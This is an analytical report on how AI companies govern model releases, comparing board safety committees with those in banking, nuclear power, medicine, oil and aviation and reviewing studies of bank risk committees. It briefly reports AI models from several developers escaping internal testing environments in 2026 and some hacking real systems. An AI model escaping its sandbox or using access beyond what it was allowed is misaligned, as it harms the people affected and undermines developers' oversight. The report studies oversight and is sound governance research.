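Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI companies behave alike despite their different legal structures. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they want to benefit humanity, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and put financial interest ahead of that goal when the two conflict. She attributes this to the enormous amounts of capital AI takes, which mean every developer has to keep investors happy whatever its charter requires.

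Much of the recent record supports her. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all escaped from internal testing environments in the summer of 2026, and some hacked into real systems. A trust, a nonprofit parent and a controlling founder all failed to prevent the same kind of accident. The companies' rules have also moved in similar directions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

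The delays are the main evidence against her. Anthropic held back a model less than two weeks after its listing, when new investors were watching its sales closely. Her report came out on November 19, before Anthropic announced this. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and, in August, paused its largest planned training run. These decisions cost money in the short term, so the claim that companies always side with financial interest is too strong.

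A company can still have commercial reasons to wait. A model that hacks its customers would bring lawsuits and new regulation, and a purely profit-seeking board might well have made the same choice. Amodei also hoped the delay would encourage other developers to support a wider pause, which would make being careful less of a competitive disadvantage.

A comparison of three companies cannot separate the effect of structure from the effects of leadership, technology and timing. The most useful evidence would be a case where a trust or a committee stopped a release that management wanted. Anthropic has not disclosed one. The closest known examples are the SSC's two formal requests for a delay, both of which OpenAI's managers apparently agreed to. So Lévesque's broadest claim goes too far, but she is right that nobody has yet shown that these structures change what the companies do.

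The table compares who holds power over a release at each company. For Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, it relies on their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The SSC can halt a release; the Group's board can reverse management; the Foundation can replace the Group's directors |
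| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team; the board's safety and risk committee; the trustees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | The full board; the trust indirectly, by replacing the directors it elects |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Safety staff | Management, with internal councils approving plans for dangerous capabilities | The full board; Page and Brin indirectly, through their votes |
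| Microsoft | Responsible AI staff; the board's public policy committee | Executive officers or their designees | The full board |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | The full board; Zuckerberg, as chief executive and controlling stockholder |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Risk owners among the staff | Management | SpaceX's board; Musk, as controlling stockholder |

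## Safety committees in banking, nuclear power, medicine, oil and aviation

No AI company has disclosed a case in which a safety committee stopped a release that management wanted. Other industries have had safety committees for much longer, and some of those committees have been tested. In the five cases below, a committee's formal power is a poor guide to how well it did. One bank's committee could fire the chief risk officer but missed the risks that destroyed the bank. A drug company ended its most valuable project on the recommendation of a committee that could only advise it.

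| Committee | What it may do | Where its information comes from | Who can overrule it | The test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk committee | Approve risk policies; at Silicon Valley Bank, also hire and fire the chief risk officer | Management, including the chief risk officer | The full board | The bank's collapse in 2023 |
| Nuclear review board | Advise the company's senior nuclear managers | Plant managers and their documents | Those managers | Corrosion at Davis-Besse, found in 2002 |
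| Data monitoring committee | Advise a trial's sponsor to continue, change or stop | A statistician who sees the results before the sponsor does | The sponsor | Pfizer's torcetrapib trial in 2006 |
| BP's board safety committee | Review how management handles safety | Mostly management | The full board | Deepwater Horizon in 2010 |
| Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee | Oversee the safety of design and production | Management and an internal safety organization | The full board | The door-panel accident in 2024 |

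### Banking: a powerful committee with poor information

Bank regulators require large American banks to have a committee of directors that deals only with risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, requires this committee to approve the bank's risk policies and oversee how managers carry them out. The committee must have a written charter, a chair from outside management, and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. It must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. These rules cover bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets and were still in force in mid-2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets a separate committee requirement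 that starts at $50 billion.

Regulation YY also gives the committee its own source of information by requiring the bank to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mostly technology companies, went further by making its risk committee responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the chief risk officer (Fortune, 2023). Inside the bank, only the full board could overrule the committee.

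The committee made little use of these powers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator had told SVB's directors this in a May 2022 letter, which the Federal Reserve published after the bank failed. The committee had not held private sessions with the chief risk officer. It relied heavily on the chief executive to judge her performance, so its right to fire her depended on the opinion of the person she was supposed to challenge. The reports it received were "limited and inconsistent", and it did not press management for better ones. Management's own risk committees were purely advisory and had no clear way to pass problems upward.

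The members may also have lacked the right background. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) lists them as a former accounting partner, a former Treasury official, a retired chief information officer, a consultant and three investors. Noah Barsky, a business professor at Villanova University, pointed out that the committee did not include the director who had run an investment bank. In their letter, the supervisors similarly complained that no board member had relevant experience managing risk at a large financial institution.

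SVB's main risk was that it had put its customers' deposits into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise, while customers could withdraw their money at any time. The board had set limits on this risk, and the Federal Reserve found that the bank had broken them on and off since 2017. In April 2022, management dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which brought the measure back within the limit without reducing the risk. When the bank began failing its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, management switched to less conservative assumptions there too. Management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November 2022.

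An AI company that writes its own tests can do the same thing. If a model scores above a danger threshold, staff can add safeguards, or they can decide that the test overstates the danger and change it, sometimes with good reason. A committee that sees only the final score cannot tell which they did, so it also needs to know about every change to the test.

The chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the bank did not fill the post until December. The risk committee met 18 times around the time of the vacancy, according to Banking Dive, far more often than Regulation YY requires. The extra meetings did not prevent the bank's failure. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and management expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

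Regulators had the power to override everyone at SVB but did not use it in time. They had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that supervisors could have cited the bank for having no chief risk officer but decided not to because it was looking for one. They also thought the bank's strong profits offset its weak controls. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

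People still disagree about why the regulators were so slow. Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the first review in less than seven weeks (Federal Reserve, 2023). They partly blamed a 2018 law that loosened rules for banks of SVB's size, and the less assertive supervision that followed. In September 2026, Federal Reserve official Michelle Bowman presented the first findings of an outside review, which rejects that explanation. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". The Federal Reserve has not released the full text, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary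 version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

The Federal Reserve responded in part by requiring examiners to send their leaders a monthly list of matters on which they were unsure whether to act. This requirement would suit an AI company whatever the cause. A rule that covers only confirmed problems would miss something like the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, which a regular list of puzzling observations might have included.

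### Nuclear power: reviewers who agreed to wait

American nuclear plants have traditionally had several layers of independent review. A nuclear review board of senior people from inside and outside the company examines safety questions and advises the executives in charge of the company's reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators also asked some plants to set up an independent safety engineering group, a small team of engineers who look for problems the operating staff have missed. Neither body is a committee of directors or can normally shut down a reactor, and management can overrule both.

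The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had used both kinds of review. In March 2002, according to the GAO (2004), the investigative arm of Congress, workers there found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the very high-pressure water.

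The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years and left plenty of signs. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a brochure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists filters clogged with boric acid and particles of corroded metal, deposits on the air coolers, and large amounts of boric acid on the reactor lid. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the damage if they had followed up on earlier experience.

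In August 2002, FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, explained to the NRC why its reviewers had not caught the problem. According to the NRC's transcript (2002), the company's review board met regularly but did not usually visit the plant during refueling outages, because the staff were too busy. Workers can inspect the reactor lid during an outage, so the board was usually absent at the one time when its members could have checked the managers' account themselves.

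The safety engineering group had a more direct chance when managers asked it whether they could postpone a change to the structure around the lid that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. The engineers seemed uneasy and asked whether the plant could do the work one or two outages sooner, but agreed to wait. John Grobe, who chaired the NRC's panel, said that even the independent group "had a production focus".

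A third set of reviewers, in quality assurance, told management in 1999 that the plant's investigations of its own problems were poor and that the same faults kept coming back. Senior managers did little about it. In 2000 the reviewers wrongly reported that workers had cleaned the lid thoroughly, although the person responsible had never gone to look at it.

These reviewers did not insist on anything, so nobody had to overrule them. FENOC, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plant, blamed a focus on production combined with "taking minimum actions to meet regulatory requirements" in its *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). Independent reviewers who spend years among people with that attitude can easily come to share it.

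The NRC hesitated as well. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, an account by industry critics, its staff had prepared an order to shut the plant by December 31, 2001, to inspect the tubes. The staff then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* also criticized the delay. The reactor could have failed during those extra weeks, though it did not.

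The NRC was much firmer once it knew about the cavity, and the plant stayed shut for two years. In February 2004, the NRC (2004) declined to clear one of the last conditions for a restart because staff in some key departments had answered a safety survey more negatively than eight months earlier. Its inspectors also objected that the company averaged its ratings when judging whether it was ready, so good marks on minor matters could hide a serious weakness. The company switched to judging each item separately. A safety committee that gets a one-page summary of an AI model's test results should watch for the same problem.

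In FirstEnergy's own investigation, FENOC listed a member of the company's review board among the people who assessed management's decisions, although the board's own performance was also at issue. The review of the Hugging Face breach had a similar flaw, because OpenAI had the SSC oversee it. FirstEnergy did at least bring in an outsider, Darrell Eisenhut, to assess the review board separately.

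### Medicine: advice that companies usually take

A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who follow the results of a clinical trial while it is running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires such a committee only for certain emergency research. It describes how these committees should work in its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, and published a draft update in 2024. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor, usually the drug company that pays for the trial, makes the decision. The sponsor also normally picks and pays the committee's members.

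This committee is weak by the standards of the five-step scale, but its strength comes from seeing results that the company does not. In a typical large trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or an existing treatment, and the patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is getting which. A separate statistician breaks the results down by treatment group and shows them only to the committee, in a closed session. Company staff can attend the open part of the meeting, which covers matters such as how many patients have enrolled and whether the records are complete.

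The FDA recommends this secrecy mainly to protect the science, since a company that saw early results might change the trial to suit those results. But the secrecy also reverses the usual relationship between a committee and management, because a chief executive who wants to reject the committee's advice has no figures of their own to support their case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority over the trial, but the committee has most of the real authority.

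In 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol, in a trial called ILLUMINATE with about 15,000 patients. Half took torcetrapib with a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half took the statin alone. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on torcetrapib. On November 30, chief executive Jeffrey Kindler told investors that it would be among the most important medicines of its generation.

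The monitoring committee had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others. If the drug made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. The committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer heard this on December 2 and ended the trial and gave up on the drug the same day. Pfizer's shares fell about 11% the next trading day. Barter and colleagues published the final count in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2007: 93 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the other.

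Pfizer could lawfully have asked for another month of data, but it had several reasons not to. The trial depended on hundreds of doctors, who could not ethically keep giving patients a drug once they knew that the monitoring committee thought it was killing people. The hospitals' ethics boards could have withdrawn their approval. The FDA expects sponsors to report safety recommendations from these committees, and it can order a trial to stop. If Pfizer had continued and more patients had died, plaintiffs would have used the committee's letter as evidence that the company had been warned.

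It also helps that the company and the committee usually agree before the first patient enrolls on what the committee will measure, when it will meet, and roughly how large a difference would justify stopping. Because the company accepts these rules before anyone knows whom they will hurt, it cannot easily claim afterward that they were unreasonable. The committee still uses judgment, because no rule can cover every pattern of side effects.

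A committee can also take a dispute outside the company. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee thought the company had relied on outdated figures and told both AstraZeneca and the US government agencies involved. One of the agencies made the concern public within a day, and two days later the company published a revised figure of 76%. The difference was small, but few AI safety committees could get their company's public claims corrected so quickly.

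The system protects patients better against trials that go on too long than against trials that end too soon. In 2000 the sponsor of CONVINCE, a large trial of a blood-pressure drug, closed it about two years early for commercial reasons. The patients had taken part in research that could no longer answer its main question, and no monitoring committee could have forced the company to continue. This weakness matters less for AI releases, where the usual worry is that a company will go ahead.

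An AI company could copy much of this arrangement. In the Friday release example, management saw the hacking results first and the committee got a summary three days before launch. Under a system like Pfizer's, the committee and management would have agreed months earlier on how many attempts the testers would make and which tools the model would have. The testers would have sent the full results to the committee's own analyst before anyone in management saw them. The company could not withhold as much from its researchers as Pfizer does, because they need test results to improve the model. But it could withhold the results of a final round of tests just before release.

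### Oil: the wrong measure of safety

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180. BP's board already had a committee on ethics and the environment, which later became the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. Its members were outside directors who reviewed how management handled these risks and reported to the full board. They did not approve individual projects, and the full board could disregard their advice.

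BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. The Baker Panel examined safety at BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. Its central finding was that BP had confused personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and cuts, with process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks. BP tracked injury rates closely, and because these were improving, managers believed that its refineries were becoming safer, even though injury rates are a very poor measure of the chance of an explosion.

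The directors had the same mistaken impression. The panel found that the board had monitored process safety using information from corporate management, and that the refineries' safety systems worked much less well than the company thought. It concluded that the board had not made sure management put an effective system in place. It recommended that BP hire an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years. BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, which gave the directors a regular source of information independent of management.

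Wilson's job covered the American refineries but not offshore drilling. On April 20, 2010, gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months. The accident cost BP more than $60 billion.

Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work. The Baker Panel had warned about this kind of measure three years earlier.

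The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in January 2011 that BP had changed its plans for sealing the well several times in the last week or so without formally assessing the risks. On the final day, the crew ran a pressure test to see whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The readings suggested a leak, but the crew convinced themselves that there was a harmless explanation. BP had given them no standard procedure for interpreting the result, and the government did not require the test.

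BP applied the panel's lessons most thoroughly to the part of the company where the last accident had happened. That is a fairer criticism than saying its directors should have corrected a reading on a rig that evening, which no board committee could have done. The directors could have asked in 2007 who was checking process safety offshore, and whether that person reported to anyone other than the well managers. AI companies risk a similar mistake if they respond to the Hugging Face breach by isolating cybersecurity tests better but leaving other tests as they were.

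After the spill, BP created a safety and operational risk division that had its own experts inside the operating units and the authority to intervene in the units' work. The board also formed a separate committee to oversee the response in the Gulf. The division was probably the more important change, because its staff were close enough to a well to notice a bad decision in time to reverse it.

### Aviation: Boeing after 2019

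Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes that later led to the 2021 ruling on its directors' oversight. The committee oversees safety in the design, production and delivery of Boeing's aircraft. It can question managers and hire its own advisers, but managers decide whether an individual airplane is ready to leave the factory. The full board can overrule the committee, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can overrule the company by grounding its airplanes.

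Boeing also tried to give its directors better safety information. It set up a Product and Services Safety organization, whose duties included investigating employees' concerns about undue pressure, and gave it a direct line to the new committee. In the settlement of the stockholders' lawsuit, the directors' insurers paid the money, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety and to keep at least three such directors on the board. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

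All of this was in place when the door panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on January 5, 2024. Nobody died, largely because no passenger was in the seat beside the hole. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that a supplier's crew could repair rivets, but nobody recorded its removal, so no inspector knew to check it. In their final report in 2025, the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak FAA supervision had contributed.

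The committee's members could not have known about the four bolts, but they knew from earlier reports that some employees certified work they had not completed. As with Deepwater Horizon, the question is whether they should have slowed production because progress on a known weakness was slow.

An expert panel reported more broadly on safety at Boeing seven weeks after the accident. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, and the panel had begun work in early 2023, before the accident. Its members read thousands of pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed employees at several sites. They found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had adopted new safety procedures, but employees found them confusing and did not always know how to use them. Some employees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation, in part because the managers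 who decided their pay could also investigate their complaints. The panel made 53 recommendations.

These findings suggest that a committee and better reporting lines are not enough. Boeing had a committee of directors with relevant experience, an internal safety organization and a channel for complaints, but the improvements were much weaker on the factory floor than at the top of the company. An AI company's safety committee might therefore learn more from a survey of whether testers feel able to delay a launch than from another presentation by the head of safety.

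The FAA acted faster than the committee could, grounding 171 airplanes the day after the accident. It later limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 jets a month, which Boeing's directors could have done themselves at any time. The FAA did not raise that limit until October 2025.

### What separated success from failure

Pfizer's committee differed most clearly from the other four in seeing the evidence before management did. SVB's directors learned about liquidity from the people who were changing the assumptions. FirstEnergy's review board stayed away when the reactor was open, and BP's board relied on figures from headquarters. Boeing's committee did have other channels, so a direct channel to the board is not enough by itself, and employees must also be willing to use it.

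Pfizer's committee also had an easier job. It had to answer one question about one drug, and deaths are hard to misclassify. The other committees had to oversee whole companies, with thousands of decisions a week. A committee with a subject that broad tends to receive broad summaries, and in four of these cases the summaries contained reassuring measures that had little to do with the main danger: good profits at SVB, few injuries at BP, a clean report on the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, and new procedures at Boeing. An AI committee that decides on one release at a time is more like Pfizer's committee than BP's, at least if it chooses the measures itself.

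All four failures also involved delays in fixing known problems. SVB broke its own limits for years, and Davis-Besse postponed work on the structure around its reactor lid from one outage to the next. Each time, waiting a little longer looked reasonable because nothing had gone wrong yet. Committees could guard against this by giving every exception an expiry date and requiring a vote to renew it. Failing to vote would then stop the activity, as it does under an approval right.

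Formal power to overrule management mattered less than one might expect, because the committees that failed rarely got as far as confronting it. Such power can still be useful. Pfizer's committee could rely on doctors, ethics boards and the FDA to back it up, but a committee without such allies may well need a veto to have the same effect.

Five cases cannot establish how often safety committees work. Four of them are famous because of serious failures, and successes, such as a bank whose risk committee kept it out of trouble, do not prompt investigations. Researchers have compared committees across many banks to avoid this problem.

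### Where the comparison with AI is weak

These industries have more settled safety standards than AI does. Engineers know how thick a reactor lid has to be, and an airplane's design specifies how many bolts a part needs. A committee in one of these industries can usually begin a safety review by checking whether the standard has been met. AI companies have no agreed test for whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, so committee members can disagree about the standard itself. Management will also often know more about the tests than the committee does.

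Standards in other industries also have gaps. BP's crew had no standard procedure for the most important test, and SVB's measures met the board's limits only because managers had adjusted the assumptions. Standards tend to be weakest for new or unusual activities, and most of what an AI company does is new or unusual.

AI companies also have much less accident data. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and report near misses as well as crashes, so investigators can spot a fault that shows up once in a million flights. A drug trial has a comparison group, which is how Pfizer's committee could tell that torcetrapib was the likely cause of the extra deaths. An AI model may be on the market for only a few months before its maker replaces it, and there is no comparison group to show how many cyberattacks would have happened without it.

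A trial release to a small group cannot fully make up for this. Suppose a company gives a model to 10,000 users and sees no serious misuse. A standard rule in statistics is that after $n$ cases with no bad outcome, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Here that rate is 3 in 10,000 users, which would still allow up to about 300,000 cases among a billion users. The rule also holds only if the first users resemble the later ones, and criminals are unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial. Early access is useful for finding common problems, but a safety committee should not treat a month without serious misuse as evidence against rare disasters.

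The third weakness in the comparison is that no American agency seems to have a routine power over frontier models like those regulators hold in the other industries. The FDA can halt a trial, the FAA can ground a fleet, the NRC can close a reactor, and bank regulators can take over a bank. State AI laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, although an attorney general can ask a court for an order. The European Union's AI Act goes further. From August 2026, the European Commission is due to have the power to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

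Regulators with these powers still waited too long at SVB and Davis-Besse, so giving an agency the authority to stop a release would not ensure that it acted. But the possibility that it will act changes the debate inside a company. A drug company's executives know that if they reject their monitoring committee's advice, the FDA may soon ask them why. If OpenAI's managers rejected a request from the SSC, the committee would depend mostly on the Foundation's board to enforce its rights.

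## What studies find about the effects of board committees

Too few companies build frontier AI models for a statistical study of whether their board committees improve safety. Banks are the best substitute, because many have had risk committees for years and their losses are easy to measure. Research on banks suggests that a committee is most likely to help when its members understand the risks and the board set it up by choice. Requiring reluctant banks to create one seems to have done very little.

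### Risk management at large banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies in each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six items in the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk. A bank scored higher if at least one independent director on the committee had worked in finance, and if the committee met more often than average.

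Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. The average bank lost 4.7% on such days. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical gap between banks) could expect to lose about 4.4% on such days the following year. When they compared each bank only with itself at other times, the figure was about 4.1%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans.

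Most of the score concerns the chief risk officer, so the study also tested the committee items separately. In the crisis years, banks with more experienced and active committees had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better stock returns. Over the full period, only the chief risk officer's relative pay predicted lower tail risk, and that link disappeared when the study compared each bank with itself over time. The evidence that committees in particular helped therefore comes from a single crisis.

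The committee items are also crude. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee, for example, would have counted as very active.

### Why a useful committee can look harmful

Companies in more danger have more reason to form a committee. Suppose there are 2,000 companies, and half of them hold data that hackers badly want. Among companies without a cybersecurity committee, hackers break into 20% of these targets each year and 4% of the others. A committee cuts both rates by a quarter. Of the targets, 800 set up a committee, compared with 200 of the others.

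| | Attractive targets with a break-in | Other companies with a break-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a committee | 120 of 800 (15%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 126 of 1,000 (12.6%) |
| Without a committee | 40 of 200 (20%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

The committee reduces break-ins in both groups, but a researcher who looked only at the combined totals would conclude that committees make break-ins more likely. Researchers could make the same mistake if companies form committees just after a breach. A good committee may also find break-ins that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would raise the recorded number.

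A 2016 study by Higgs and colleagues found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach in a given year than companies without one. The difference came mainly from recently formed committees and shrank as committees became more established. This pattern would be expected if companies had formed the committees because they already had security problems.

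*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral dissertation, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, most forms of board expertise and oversight were associated with more breaches. Frank then used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between companies, such as how much valuable data they hold. With this method, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches. But fixed effects cannot remove differences that change over time. If a company hires a better head of security in the year it forms a committee, the analysis may credit the committee with a drop in breaches that the new hire caused.

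Companies do seem to react to breaches in this way. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarizes research showing that breached companies are more likely to write oversight of information technology into their audit committees' charters. Matching each breached company with a similar unbreached one would not fully solve the problem, because researchers can match companies only on characteristics they can observe, and outsiders rarely know how attractive a company is to hackers.

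At banks, the bias may run in the opposite direction and make strong risk management look more effective than it is, because a cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years than other banks, and did not strengthen it any faster.

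To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later risk management score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's peers may influence how it manages risk, but they should not directly affect its losses years later. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. The method fails if banks of similar size were also changing in other ways, for example by moving into the same kinds of lending. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that a bank's changing appetite for risk may explain part of their result.

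### When the law requires a committee

A legal requirement avoids much of this problem because companies no longer choose whether to have a committee. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee. The largest also had to appoint a chief risk officer.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), by Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues, describes two tests of the law. One compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or a chief risk officer with the change at banks that already had them. The other compared banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018, using five measures of risk. The requirement was associated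 with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no fall in risk at banks that set up a committee because of the law. Banks that had set one up before 2010 had smaller losses on their worst days afterwards, but their share prices were more volatile overall.

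The clearest benefit came from expertise. Among the banks that acted early, those where half the committee's members had relevant expertise had lower bad loans than those where none did, by 0.25% of the bank's assets. This is a large difference, since bad loans averaged 0.5% of assets at banks with risk committees in 2006. However, an MBA was enough to count as relevant expertise.

Boards formed these early committees voluntarily, so differences in outcomes may not be due to the committees themselves. A board that recruits experts to a risk committee before the law requires it probably takes risk seriously in other ways too.

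The two bank studies also disagree about the financial crisis. In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in Stulz and colleagues' sample had a risk committee. These banks did no better in the crisis than the rest, and the committee members' expertise made no clear difference. The studies may disagree partly because Ellul and Yerramilli included committees that combined risk with auditing, while Stulz and colleagues left them out. Ellul and Yerramilli also took account of how often committees met. With so few banks, modest differences in method can change the result.

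Stulz and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the law achieved so little. A bank that mostly makes ordinary loans can judge its risks from its accounts, which an audit committee already checks, but one that trades complex derivatives needs forward-looking measures of risk. There is no standard rulebook for those measures, so it helps to have a few directors who can tell whether they are reliable. Before the law, larger and more complex banks were more likely to have a risk committee. The law also covered simpler banks, whose new committees may have had little to add. By this reasoning, AI companies are strong candidates for a committee, because their safety tests are hard to interpret and also lack a standard rulebook.

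A committee can also do its job without reducing risk. Directors who trust their bank's risk measures may let it take more risk. Similarly, an AI company's board might approve a more capable model because its safety committee had checked the safeguards.

One of the researchers interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks, about what their committees do. The chairs said they dealt directly with the chief risk officer, without going through the chief executive, and that regulatory matters took up just over half of their meeting time on average. It is unclear whether this left enough time for new problems. When the researchers had two AI models read the bank interviews, one model classified 38% of the chairs who gave a clear answer as saying they had enough time, and the other classified 75% that way.

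The chairs reported rarely disagreeing with management about risk policy, averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. But people who run committees are unlikely to describe them as rubber stamps, and disagreement could be rare either because management respects the committee or because the committee is timid. The same doubt applies to Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's SSC had met no pushback.

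### What the rest of the board loses

Moving work into a committee can leave both its members and the other directors less informed. In *Death by committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) studied committees made up entirely of outside directors. These committees accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010.

Their explanation draws on Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. An executive who sits on a committee votes on its decisions and therefore has a reason to share information. One who attends by invitation can influence a decision only through what they tell the members, so they may hold back facts that would change the committee's conclusion.

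The data fit this explanation. As more meetings moved into outsider-only committees, outside directors' purchases of the company's shares performed worse, and investors reacted less favorably to them, as if they thought those directors knew less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of work done in these committees' meetings was associated with a 0.72% weaker stock market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. Adams and colleagues also looked at the shift toward committees around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 corporate governance law. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation shift was associated with a fall of 0.45% to 2.49% in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets.

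The study supports the worry that OpenAI's SSC lost useful information when Sam Altman and the senior employees left it. But Adams and colleagues measured losses to stockholders. If a safety committee made a company worth 2% less and prevented one serious accident, the public would probably think the loss worthwhile.

### Boards and workplace injuries

Injury studies measure harm to people, which is closer to what a safety committee is meant to prevent. In *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang examine a 2003 change in stock exchange rules that required most of a company's directors to be independent. According to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, they used data from 1996 to 2008 on 377 companies, 88 of which had to change their boards.

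Injury and illness rates at the affected companies fell by 9% of the average rate, relative to companies that already had independent boards. The chance that a workplace violated federal safety standards fell by 17%. The affected companies also spent more on safety and tied the chief executive's pay to it more often. Moving to a fully independent audit committee also improved safety, even though audit committees mainly deal with accounts.

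These gains were concentrated at companies with large holdings by long-term investors who favored good treatment of employees. Guo and Wang argue that directors need stockholders' votes, so they pursue safety about as far as the stockholders want. If that is right, the effect of a safety committee at an AI company will depend partly on who elects its members. The basic finding is also in dispute. Other researchers, using the reforms of the same period, found that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards.

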